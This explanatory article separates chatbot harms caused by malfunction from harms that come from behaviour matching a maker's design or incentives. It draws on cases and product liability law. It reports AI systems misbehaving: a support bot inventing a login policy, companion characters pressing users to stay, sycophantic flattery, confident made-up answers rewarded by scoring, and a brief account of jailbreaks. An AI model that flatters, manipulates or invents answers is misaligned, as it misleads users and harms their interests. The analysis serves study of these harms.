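# Harms from chatbots working as designed versus harms from malfunction

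## How chatbots are trained, released and checked

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Some harm from chatbots comes from malfunction, which is behaviour that departs from the maker's rules and design. Harm by design comes from behaviour that meets those rules, or that the maker's training rewards and its business measures select for. A company usually finds a malfunction by comparing what the chatbot did with what it should have done, and this comparison doesn't reveal harm when the two match.

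In April 2025, users of Cursor, a coding assistant made by Anysphere, found that switching devices logged them out. Those who wrote to customer support got an email from "Sam" that blamed a new login policy. Goldman's *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025) reported that no such policy existed and that Sam was a bot. Some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions, and a cofounder apologised on Reddit for the incorrect response. The email looks like a malfunction because it was false, it hurt the company, and the company disowned it. So does the wrong answer about bereavement refunds from Air Canada's website chatbot, which led to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

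When a user tells an AI companion that it is time to go, the companion may reply that it has one more thing to say first. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found replies that pressed the user to stay after 37% of the farewells examined on popular companion apps. Such a reply need not contain a false statement, and it suits the character that the app offers. It also keeps the user in a product that earns more when people use it more. A tester looking for errors would struggle to find one in such a reply, though transcripts alone cannot show whether anyone at these companies planned the tactic.

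### Companions and assistants

A companion chatbot is one that its maker offers for a continuing personal relationship, such as a friendship or romance. Replika, Character.ai and Chai are examples. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are general assistants, which their makers offer for almost any kind of question or task.

This distinction is based on how products are marketed, and users do not keep to it. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) prefer to define an AI companion by the companionship it provides, whatever its designer intended, and they note that people also turn to ChatGPT and Claude for social and therapeutic support. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of a ChatGPT update that went wrong, that people had started to use the product for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much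 even a year earlier. Knox and colleagues cite an estimate by Common Sense Media, a US organisation that studies children's use of media, that 52% of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month. Harms typical of companion apps can therefore also occur in products that are not marketed as companions.

### From language model to product

Developers begin with pre-training, in which they repeatedly adjust a neural network to better predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous quantity of text. This produces a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text. The model has absorbed a great deal of information, but a plausible continuation may still be false, such as an email explaining a login policy that doesn't exist.

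A base model is poor at conversation, so developers train it further. OpenAI describes two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model responds to prompts, the developer rates the responses with reward signals, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The developer needs to be able to score a response, but doesn't have to specify in advance what a good one looks like.

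OpenAI's training signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published rules and liked by users. The company says that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour. It does not publish a formula, but a weighted sum shows how the weights can matter. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 80% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65, even though nobody has written a rule in favour of flattery.

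Data on user approval can come from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each ChatGPT answer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that added a reward signal based on these ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests.

Anthropic gives a written document a larger role in training. In the company's "Constitutional AI" method, as Fortune (2026) describes it, the model critiques and revises its own responses against stated principles during training, so the training does not rely on human feedback alone. Under either approach, the written rules are one influence among several. The operative objective is whatever the training rewards and the measures used at release favour in practice, and it may differ from the written rules.

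Training also continues after a chatbot is released. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and the model was for a time the main one behind ChatGPT. Within a year of the launch, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff tested many small changes separately, combined them into a single model and then evaluated that model. People who used ChatGPT throughout that year therefore used several somewhat different models under the same name.

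The model is only one part of what users deal with. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) names memory, custom instructions, monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies among the layers around it. Of the layers around the model, the system prompt, memory and filters matter most for what follows.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company running the chatbot places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It can give the chatbot a name and a personality, or put subjects off limits. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline whose system prompt forbids discussing current weather, presumably so that customers don't mistake a casual remark for an authoritative forecast of delays. A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, without retraining the model. OpenAI did this late one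 Sunday in April 2025 to reduce its chatbot's flattery, then began restoring the older model the next day.

Memory stores details from earlier conversations and supplies them to the model in later ones, which would otherwise start without them. A chatbot with memory can bring up a user's divorce or new job weeks after the user mentioned it. This makes an assistant more useful and a companion chatbot more like an acquaintance.

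Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that scan what the user types or what the main model produces. They can block a message or replace it with a crisis line number. Makers can also add other features outside the model. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI announced a pop-up that suggests a break during long sessions.

### Who writes the rules

OpenAI first published its written rules, the Model Spec, in 2024. The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), consists mostly of direct instructions to the model, with a "chain of command" for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users. Some of OpenAI's rules cannot be overridden by developers or users, but many more are defaults. For example, the default is against abuse, but a user who asks for a comic insult can generally have one.

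Anyone at OpenAI may comment on the Model Spec or propose changes, according to the company, and product, legal and communications staff contribute alongside researchers and safety staff. One stated purpose of publishing it is to help outsiders tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not fully match the Model Spec, since training can lag behind a new version or accidentally teach something contrary to it. It treats accidental conflicts as serious bugs, which it resolves either by changing the model's behaviour or by revising the Model Spec to match it.

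Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution by Askell and colleagues, which the company calls the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave. It relies less on fixed rules and more on explained values that the model should apply with judgement. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that clear rules make violations easier to identify. Anthropic sets the outer bounds on Claude's behaviour, the businesses that build products on Claude ("operators") can adjust it within those bounds, and users can adjust it further as far as the operator allows. Under the constitution, Claude should not foster excessive engagement or reliance when this is not in the person's genuine interest, and it should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is.

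Meta kept the rules for its chatbots internal, so Knox and colleagues rely on a 2025 press report for what those rules allowed. Users can also write some of a chatbot's instructions. Character.ai advertises millions of characters that its users have created, so they shape much of a given chatbot's manner on that platform.

### How makers earn money

Companion apps earn mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. De Freitas and colleagues point out that all three bring in more money when users engage for longer and do not leave. Of the six apps they studied, three carried advertising and all but Flourish sold premium add-ons. Flourish is a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its legal charter.

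Sometimes developers build a commercial goal directly into a chatbot. Knox and colleagues cite XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, whose developers explicitly optimised it for engagement. In other cases, money influences behaviour less directly, and the incentive depends on how the customer pays. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee brings in no extra revenue by chatting for another hour but uses more of the maker's computing power, so the maker's interest is in getting the subscriber to renew. With advertising, each further answer is another place to put an advertisement. Developers who access a model through a programming interface often pay according to how much they use it.

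OpenAI now has all of these sources of income. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) announced a trial of advertisements below ChatGPT's answers for American adults on the free tier and on Go, its $8-a-month plan. More expensive plans would not carry advertisements. By the end of August, advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers to date and over 1.2 billion weekly users. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* describes the expansion as an attempt to earn more from advertising and so help cover the cost of AI.

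In its January announcement, OpenAI promised that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". Critics doubt that users can rely on such promises. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, raises the question of how anyone could trust a model to put accuracy before profit if its maker had trained it to generate advertising revenue. This argument is about incentives and offers no evidence that OpenAI has trained a model in this way.

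The measures a company watches are more informative than its income alone. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added that it pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because a return shows that the product is useful enough to come back to. OpenAI may well be right about most users, but a return rate doesn't distinguish people who come back every day because the chatbot solves problems at work from those who have grown dependent on it. Anthropic admits to "a commercial incentive that might affect what dispositions and traits we elicit".

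### Checks before and after release

The fullest public description of a release process is OpenAI's, from May 2025. Before customers see a candidate model, staff run offline tests in which they score its answers to fixed sets of prompts. These tests cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI has since added test scenarios that cover as many of the statements in its Model Spec as possible. Separate safety tests can block a launch. In May 2025 they dealt mostly with malicious users, but also included high-stakes questions about suicide and health.

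Experienced staff also talk to the new model to see whether it feels right in use. OpenAI calls these trials "vibe checks". In red-teaming, people inside or outside the company try to make the system behave in ways that count as failures.

After these checks, the company runs an A/B test, giving random groups of users different versions and comparing how the groups behave. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, which of two answers people prefer side by side, and patterns of use. In a user trial, by contrast, participants agree to be studied, and researchers can measure how the chatbot affects them as well as how they rate it.

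Engineers in older industries also use hazard analysis, a structured search for states of a whole system that can lead to harm, including those in which no part has failed. In an audit, someone outside the team that built a system examines the system or its maker against stated criteria. Some auditors study a company's documents and decisions. Others can examine only the product. De Freitas and colleagues, for example, sent goodbye messages to companion apps and recorded the replies.

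After a public release, staff monitor usage, complaints and other signals for problems that earlier checks missed. If they find any, they can change the system prompt or restore an older model. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI's staff monitored early use and user feedback for two days before intervening.

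## What counts as working as designed and what counts as malfunction

Staff who monitor a released chatbot have to sort complaints about it. Inventing a login policy is plainly a fault. Begging a user to stay, as a companion chatbot might, could be a fault, a feature or something nobody at the company has considered. Engineers decide such questions by comparing behaviour with requirements. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, defines a failure as a component's inability to perform its intended function, as set by its specified requirements. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in so short a distance. Without specified or assumed requirements, nothing a component does can count as a failure.

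### Four reference points

People disagree about which requirements a chatbot must meet to count as working. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) considers several definitions of working AI and finds all of them incomplete. Fitness for the intended use is a poor standard when that use is impossible. A vendor's specification may not address the problem at hand. The expectations of everyone affected are too broad, because they include wider ethical complaints about AI.

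*Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a narrower scheme. It separates the task designers want a system to perform, the proxy objective they give it to learn from, and what it actually does. Chatbots call for a finer division, since designers may want something other than what users need, and makers now also write rules for behaviour. A scheme for chatbots should therefore separate what users need, what the written rules require, what the operative objective rewards, and what the system does.

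Suppose that a companion app user who needs sleep says good night at one in the morning, and the character replies that it will be lonely. The maker's written rules say that characters should respect a user's wish to leave, so the reply is a malfunction. But the maker releases whichever version people talk to for longest, so in practice the app is optimised for long sessions. If the user loses a night's sleep because of the reply, that is also harm by design, because the release metric selects for such replies.

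The two labels can therefore apply to one event. The table sorts harmful behaviour by both standards.

| | Training rewards or release metrics favour it | They do not favour it |
|---|---|---|
| It meets the written rules | Harm by design on both counts | Harm by design, because the rules allow it |
| It breaks the written rules | Malfunction by the rules, harm by design by the metric | Malfunction only |

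The overlap matters for repairs. A company that looked only at its rules would retrain the character to say good night politely and consider the problem fixed. But if it kept choosing versions by session length, the next version would be under the same pressure to prolong conversations.

OpenAI tested how well its models follow its Model Spec, the company's written rules for their behaviour, using 596 short conversations about 225 points in the document (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). An automated grader scored each response from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. The other responses are malfunctions under the written rules, though many would harm nobody. In one test, for example, a bot told to write a single haiku fails if it writes the three that the user asked for. This kind of test cannot detect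 a harmful rule, because a model that obeys the rule passes.

Engineers describe this difference as one between verification, checking whether they built the system right, and validation, checking whether they built the right system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to AI and adds that neither exercise generally captures how a complex system will behave in real use.

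Some philosophers doubt that software can malfunction in the ordinary sense. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, distinguish dysfunction, in which an artefact doesn't do what it is supposed to, from misfunction, in which it may do what it is supposed to but also has unintended and undesirable effects. They argue that a program, as opposed to a particular copy of it, cannot dysfunction. On a strong version of this view, every software problem without a hardware failure is a design error. De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, reply that the argument rests on presuppositions about software and its creators, including one they call "complete control". That presupposition fits a refund calculator better than a neural network, whose developers reward good responses without writing the steps that produce them. It therefore makes sense to say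 that a chatbot is malfunctioning even when every copy of the model behaves the same way.

### Misuse, intended harm and side effects

The *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts wrote for governments, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, criticises the report for treating safety mainly as a matter of what models output. A chatbot character that acts lonely at one in the morning fits awkwardly into all three groups, because nobody has used it maliciously, it may be working as its maker wants, and the harm falls on one person.

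In misuse, a user uses the chatbot for a harmful purpose that its maker's rules forbid, such as writing phishing emails to steal passwords. In intended harm, the maker wants the harm itself, as when a criminal builds a chatbot to extract bank details. Harm by design can occur even when the user follows the rules and the maker doesn't want to hurt anyone. The maker of a companion app, for example, may want only subscriptions, and would presumably be glad to get them without harming users.

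Harm is "by design" here if the developers' rules allowed it or their metrics rewarded it, even if they did not intend it. AI researchers have often described such harm as accidental, meaning that it was unintended, so the same event can be both. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines accidents in machine learning as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design, and includes cases in which developers chose the wrong objective. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe "specification gaming", in which a system satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, like a student who copies homework to get good marks.

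A feature may work exactly as its maker intended and still hurt people in a way that nobody could have predicted. This is harm from working as designed, though the maker deserves less blame for it. Training can also have side effects that neither the rules nor the rewards favoured. If training a model to write better code also made it curt with grieving users, the curtness would be a malfunction wherever the rules call for tact.

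Dobbe objects to the *International AI Safety Report*'s description of harm from malfunctions as "unintended", because the report considers only what users intend. Ordinary users can't be expected to spot an inherent flaw. But once developers know about the flaw, they can foresee the harm, and Dobbe holds that preventing it becomes their responsibility.

### Evidence that behaviour was designed

A system's behaviour is not enough to show what it was designed to do. In 2014 the BBC exposed cheating in English tests that foreign students took in Britain, and ETS, which ran the tests, used voice recognition to look for cheats. ETS classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and a further 39% as questionable, and the Home Office began cancelling visas. It looks as though someone had tuned the system to catch as many cheats as possible, even if that meant flagging many innocent students. Raji and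 colleagues present the case as a design failure, but they concede that they cannot be sure the developers trained the model that way.

A companion chatbot's clingy goodbye is just as hard to interpret. It could come from a reward for long sessions, a system prompt that describes a needy character, or romantic fiction in the pre-training data, in which case nobody chose it. An investigator needs evidence from inside the company to tell these causes apart.

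The most direct evidence that a behaviour was designed is a document, such as a rule permitting it, an instruction in the system prompt or a plan giving the reason for it. XiaoIce's developers, for instance, wrote openly that they optimised their companion for engagement. A rulebook is weaker evidence of what a model will do, since training can depart from it.

An investigator can also look for the measure the developers used to choose the behaviour. Kroll and colleagues describe a US healthcare model meant to find patients who needed extra care. Its developers used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill people were. Black patients incur lower costs than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias and did not want this result, but they had chosen the measure that produced it. For a chatbot, a record of that choice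 would include the reward signals, their weights and the test results used to decide which version to release. OpenAI disclosed part of such a record after the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025.

Finally, a maker may learn of a harm and leave the behaviour in place. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers repeatedly warned against launching in temperatures below the rockets' design range, but schedule and other pressures overrode their warnings. Kroll and colleagues discuss this case alongside the testimony of Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, who said the company systematically ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram's effects on teenage girls' mental health.

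Inaction is the weakest of these kinds of evidence, because the company may not know how to fix the problem, or the fix may hurt other users. It is much stronger evidence of design if staff had a workable fix and managers rejected it to protect revenue. Public statements about priorities don't settle the question either. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, recall that NASA managers called safety the main goal before the *Columbia* shuttle accident. At the same time, the agency gave its shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to a launch deadline.

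### Reliable systems that are unsafe

Leveson argues that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety", where reliability means the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. On this view, a maker cannot make its product safe just by making it reliable, because harm can also occur without malfunction.

Her main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed on arrival. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, as expected. The onboard software treated the signals as proof of touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early. The legs and the software had each met their requirements, but the designers had not considered how the two would interact.

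A whole system can also be reliable and unsafe. Leveson imagines a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while releasing toxins into the neighbourhood. She distinguishes the plant's mission, producing chemicals, from the constraints on how it may do so, such as not poisoning bystanders. For a companion chatbot, engaging conversation is part of the mission, and not fostering dependence would be a constraint. If developers improve the chatbot only at its mission, it may break the constraint more often.

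Reliability is not necessary for safety either, because people can arrange a system so that failures do no damage. Operators have prevented accidents by ignoring procedures that were unsafe in the circumstances. Dobbe gives the example of weather prediction in aviation. AI forecasts are sometimes wrong, but crews get live measurements and are trained for sudden weather changes, so a bad forecast doesn't necessarily endanger the flight.

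Dobbe's example of insufficiency, an accurate facial recognition system that helps an oppressive user to marginalise a group, is less convincing here because it is closer to misuse. His earlier chapter, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), has a better example, in which developers have adjusted crime prediction software for fairness. If police already patrol some districts more heavily, their discretion will still lead to more arrests there, and those arrests become data for the next model, even if no part of the software fails.

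The lander's specification was arguably wrong, and a system that reliably met a complete specification would be safe almost by definition. This helps engineers little, because they often discover the missing requirement only after the accident. Kroll and colleagues find the same weakness in AI companies' use of benchmark scores for "safety" or "alignment". They regard good scores as necessary for responsible design, but the scores describe a model, while harm also depends on the product around it, the people who use it and the company's incentives.

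### A separate standard for hazards without a fault

In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. US crash investigators, whom Dobbe quotes, found that the car's automation "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck" in its path. They also found that the design let drivers rely too much on the automation. Inspecting the car for broken parts would not have revealed either problem.

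The car industry has a standard for hazards of this kind, published by ISO, the international standards body. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". These may lie in the specification, when engineers have asked for the wrong thing or too little, or in performance, when a sensor or algorithm isn't good enough for conditions on the road. A separate series, ISO 26262, covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. The 2019 version of ISO 21448 expressly excluded those faults and included reasonably foreseeable misuse. According to the introduction to the current edition, an acceptable level of safety requires controlling hazards from both functional insufficiencies and faults.

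A chatbot maker that borrowed this approach would search for faults and, as a separate task, ask whether a model that met its whole specification would be safe. The approach only partly fits chatbots. In a car, an "insufficiency" is a failure to meet a goal that maker and driver share, which is to arrive without a crash. A companion chatbot that keeps people talking until morning may be doing everything its maker wanted.

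### The case for looking at malfunction first

Raji and colleagues think more attention should go to malfunction. In their view, scholars, journalists and policymakers too readily assume that AI products work, and so debate the ethics of systems whose basic defect is that they don't work. They started with a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, and kept those in which the product was supposedly AI or data-driven and a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. This left 283 cases from 2012 to 2021, from which they derived ten types of failure in four groups.

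| Group | Types of failure | Example from Raji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible; practically impossible | Inferring criminality from a person's appearance |
| Engineering failures | Design; implementation; missing safety features | A smoke detector that people could switch off with an accidental wave |
| Post-deployment failures | Lack of robustness; adversarial attacks; unanticipated interactions | Police running unsuitable photographs through facial recognition |
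| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities; misrepresented capabilities | "AI" bookkeeping that human accountants mostly did by hand |

The argument for separating malfunction from other harms is partly practical. People may never agree on whether a working product's benefits outweigh its harms, but a product that doesn't work shouldn't be sold at all. Failure is often easier to measure than other harms, and consumer law already deals with it. In the United States, for example, the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without showing that the seller meant to deceive.

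Raji and colleagues also warn critics against believing advertising about AI. People who fear that an AI system will pursue the wrong goal too well assume that it can pursue a goal competently. In 2022, Raji and colleagues called the fear of losing control of such systems "extremely premature". They cite Cambridge Analytica, which was notorious for targeting voters by personality, but whose product was barely better than chance at giving people the right personality scores.

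The 283 cases show how varied AI failures are, but not that malfunction causes most of the harm, because the researchers selected cases in which the technology had failed. Their concept of dysfunction also covers much harm by design. Nest Labs, which made the smoke detector, built in the wave gesture deliberately, and a product lawyer would probably call it a design defect. Raji and colleagues count a design as a failure when its specifications do not suit the task. By that standard, a companion chatbot tuned for long sessions would be a failure if its task is to help lonely people, but a success if its task is to keep them subscribed. Their taxonomy does not settle who should define the task.

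The charge of prematurity is much less convincing now. All of the incidents happened before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Chatbots now hold long, fluent conversations, write working software and complete tasks with many steps, so it is usually sound to assume that they function. Greater competence also leaves more room for harm by design, since an app whose replies made no sense would be unlikely to keep users talking late into the night. The advice to check still holds for both kinds of harm. Chatbots still invent facts, and a critic who finds that a companion chatbot presses users to stay still has to show that the pressure works.

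### Four cases

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel was complete. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

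The reply was a malfunction when measured against the airline's policy page, and the airline accepted that the chatbot had departed from that policy. The cause of the error is unknown because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was. A language model may have invented the 90-day rule, which would be a malfunction of the model, or an employee may have typed an outdated rule into a script, in which case the software worked correctly and the mistake was in the text. The false promise helped sell two full-price tickets, but nothing in the decision suggests that Air Canada chose the wording for that reason. The tribunal did not need to consider this, because the airline's failure to take reasonable care was enough to make it liable.

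A confident made-up answer from a model whose training rewards guessing is harder to classify. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace such answers to two stages of development. In pre-training, the data contains many facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the researchers expect a base model to make up answers to at least 20% of questions about birthdays. Nobody selected for these errors, and they would arise even if the data contained no mistakes.

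Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests of AI models discourage it. They award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1−*t*) points for each error. Guessing then raises the expected score only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses three points.

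OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports results from two of the company's models that show how much the scoring matters. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, the older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model scores higher on accuracy alone. If each correct answer added one point and each error subtracted one, the older model would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer one −4.

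Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should indicate uncertainty rather than give confident information that may be wrong, so a confident invention is a malfunction by the written rules. Judged by the metric, the same invention counts as working as designed to the extent that developers train and choose models for accuracy scores. Human raters may add to the effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how reward models, which stand in for human judges during training, inherit those judges' frequent preference for confident answers over hedged ones. This is evidence of an industry-wide incentive, but to determine how far it shaped a particular chatbot, an investigator would need to know which scores that chatbot's developers used.

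The gap between 75% and 26% shows that the number of errors depends heavily on developers' choices, even if some errors are unavoidable. This weakens the objection that a maker cannot have designed what it cannot avoid, whether or not hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a mathematical proof by Xu and others that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. If the proof is correct, makers can manage and disclose the problem but not eliminate it. OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

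A jailbreak is a prompt crafted to make a model break its rules. When one succeeds, the user has misused the chatbot and a safeguard has malfunctioned. The safeguard's purpose is to resist such prompts, so a maker could argue only weakly that the model was outside the conditions it was built for. Raji and colleagues count failure under attack as dysfunction. The classification changes if the company knew of the jailbreak and left it open because a stricter filter would turn away paying customers. Each success would still break the written rules, but the company would have chosen to tolerate it.

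In the last case, a chatbot responds well to a user in distress during the first few messages and less well after several hundred. If the rules apply to conversations of any length, the later responses are malfunctions, but the company's tests may not detect them. Guo and Wolfe used short, everyday exchanges and list longer conversations among their next steps. If the safeguard's specification covers only short exchanges, no component has failed, and the case resembles the Mars Polar Lander. The safeguard and the memory feature that encourages people to keep talking both meet their specifications, but the combination causes harm. If the company selects for long conversations, the harm is by design on the metric as well. The case against the company is stronger if its staff know that the safeguard weakens in long conversations.

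## Manufacturing defects, design defects and missing warnings in product law

Proof that staff knew about a weakness helps an injured user's case, but the user doesn't always need it. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for injuries caused by the defect, even if it took all reasonable care. Such cases therefore depend mainly on whether the product was defective. American lawyers recognise three kinds of defect, and none of them exactly matches malfunction or harm by design.

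### Why strict liability arose with mass production

In 1955 William Greenman's wife gave him a Shopsmith for Christmas, a power tool that worked as a saw, drill and lathe. Two years later he was using it as a lathe when a piece of wood flew out and struck him on the head. His expert witnesses testified that the screws holding the machine together were inadequate, so that ordinary vibration could work the wood loose, and that there were better ways to fasten the parts. The jury awarded him $65,000. The manufacturer appealed, arguing that he had waited more than ten months to give notice of a breach of warranty.

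In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the Supreme Court of California upheld the award. Justice Roger Traynor wrote for a unanimous court that a manufacturer is strictly liable when a defect in its product injures someone, if it sold the product knowing that buyers would not inspect it for defects. Greenman's late notice didn't matter, because this claim didn't depend on a warranty. He also didn't have to show that anyone at the factory had been careless.

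In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) traces this rule to mass production. In the nineteenth century, an injured person could usually sue only the seller with whom they had a contract. That changed with the car early in the twentieth century, when a New York court let a driver sue Buick directly, though the driver still had to prove negligence. By mid-century, factories were selling huge numbers of goods made by methods that were often secret or beyond the public's understanding. Courts reasoned that manufacturers were best placed to test their products and could spread the cost of injuries through insurance or prices, while a customer would struggle to find the assembly-line lapse that had caused an accident. These reasons apply at least as well to a chatbot company, which holds the training records and can measure how millions of people use its product.

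### Three kinds of defect

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of US law called Restatements. They do not bind courts, but judges often follow them. Section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) divides defects into three categories.

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes in a customer's face because of a hairline fracture in the glass, while the other bottles from the same line are fine.

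A product has a design defect when it matches its blueprint but the blueprint is dangerous. Under the Restatement, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that omitting that design made the product not reasonably safe. Greenman's lathe fits this category if every Shopsmith left the factory with the same screws. The testimony about better fastenings was in effect evidence of an alternative design.

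The third category is failure to warn, in which reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk. An example is a drain cleaner that gives off toxic gas when mixed with bleach but has no warning about this on its label.

A manufacturer can still have a duty to warn after the sale if it learns of a substantial risk. Sharkey concludes that AI developers cannot red-team a model before release, document their efforts and then ignore dangers that emerge in use. The duty can also cover what other companies do with a product. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, the US Supreme Court held that the manufacturer of a "bare metal" turbine could be responsible for failing to warn about asbestos parts that another company had added. By the same reasoning, a company that supplies a language model to a companion app might have to warn users, or build in safeguards, once it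 learns of a danger in the app.

Liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects. In design and warning cases, most courts now ask whether the design or warning was reasonable, which makes these claims close to negligence claims.

### Two tests for a defective design

The older consumer-expectations test, from the Restatement's 1965 edition, treats a product as defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This works well for an exploding bottle, but few drivers have any expectation of how a fuel tank should behave in a particular kind of crash. The test is also hard to apply to companion chatbots. Someone who subscribes to a romantic character may expect it to sound sad at parting without expecting to lose a night's sleep. If clingy characters became so common that everyone expected them, the maker could argue that they were no longer defective.

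Most US courts now use some form of the risk-utility test for designs, in which the jury weighs a design's dangers against its benefits, according to Sharkey. The 1998 Restatement also requires the claimant to point to a reasonable alternative design, one that keeps the product's useful features while reducing the risk. Sharkey calls this version especially demanding and notes that courts have not widely adopted it. Even where the law doesn't require an alternative, though, a claimant who can show one has a much better chance of winning.

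An alternative design is easy to describe for a character that pleads with users to stay, because the character could say good night instead. An alternative is harder to find for a model that invents facts, because a more cautious model may also answer fewer questions. A claimant could cite OpenAI's own comparison of two models, in which the newer one made far fewer errors and gave only slightly fewer correct answers. OpenAI could reply that the newer model was not feasible when it released the older one.

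### A worked example

A calculation shows how the risk-utility test works. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a companion app has a million users, and its characters plead with anyone who tries to leave. Each year, one user in 10,000 suffers a serious psychological injury linked to late-night conversations, at an average cost of $50,000 in treatment, lost earnings and suffering. A version that says good night without pleading would prevent 80% of these injuries. The expected benefit of the change is 1/10,000 × 0.8 × $50,000, or $4 per user per year.

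The new version costs $200,000 a year to build and maintain, or 20 cents per user. Some users would miss the drama of a reluctant goodbye, a loss worth an average of $2 a year across all users. The total of $2.20 is less than $4, so a jury that accepted the figures would find the pleading design defective.

| Assumption | Chance of injury per year | Value lost per user | Injury costs avoided per user | Cost of change per user | Is the design defective? |
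|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1 in 10,000 | $2 | $4.00 | $2.20 | Yes |
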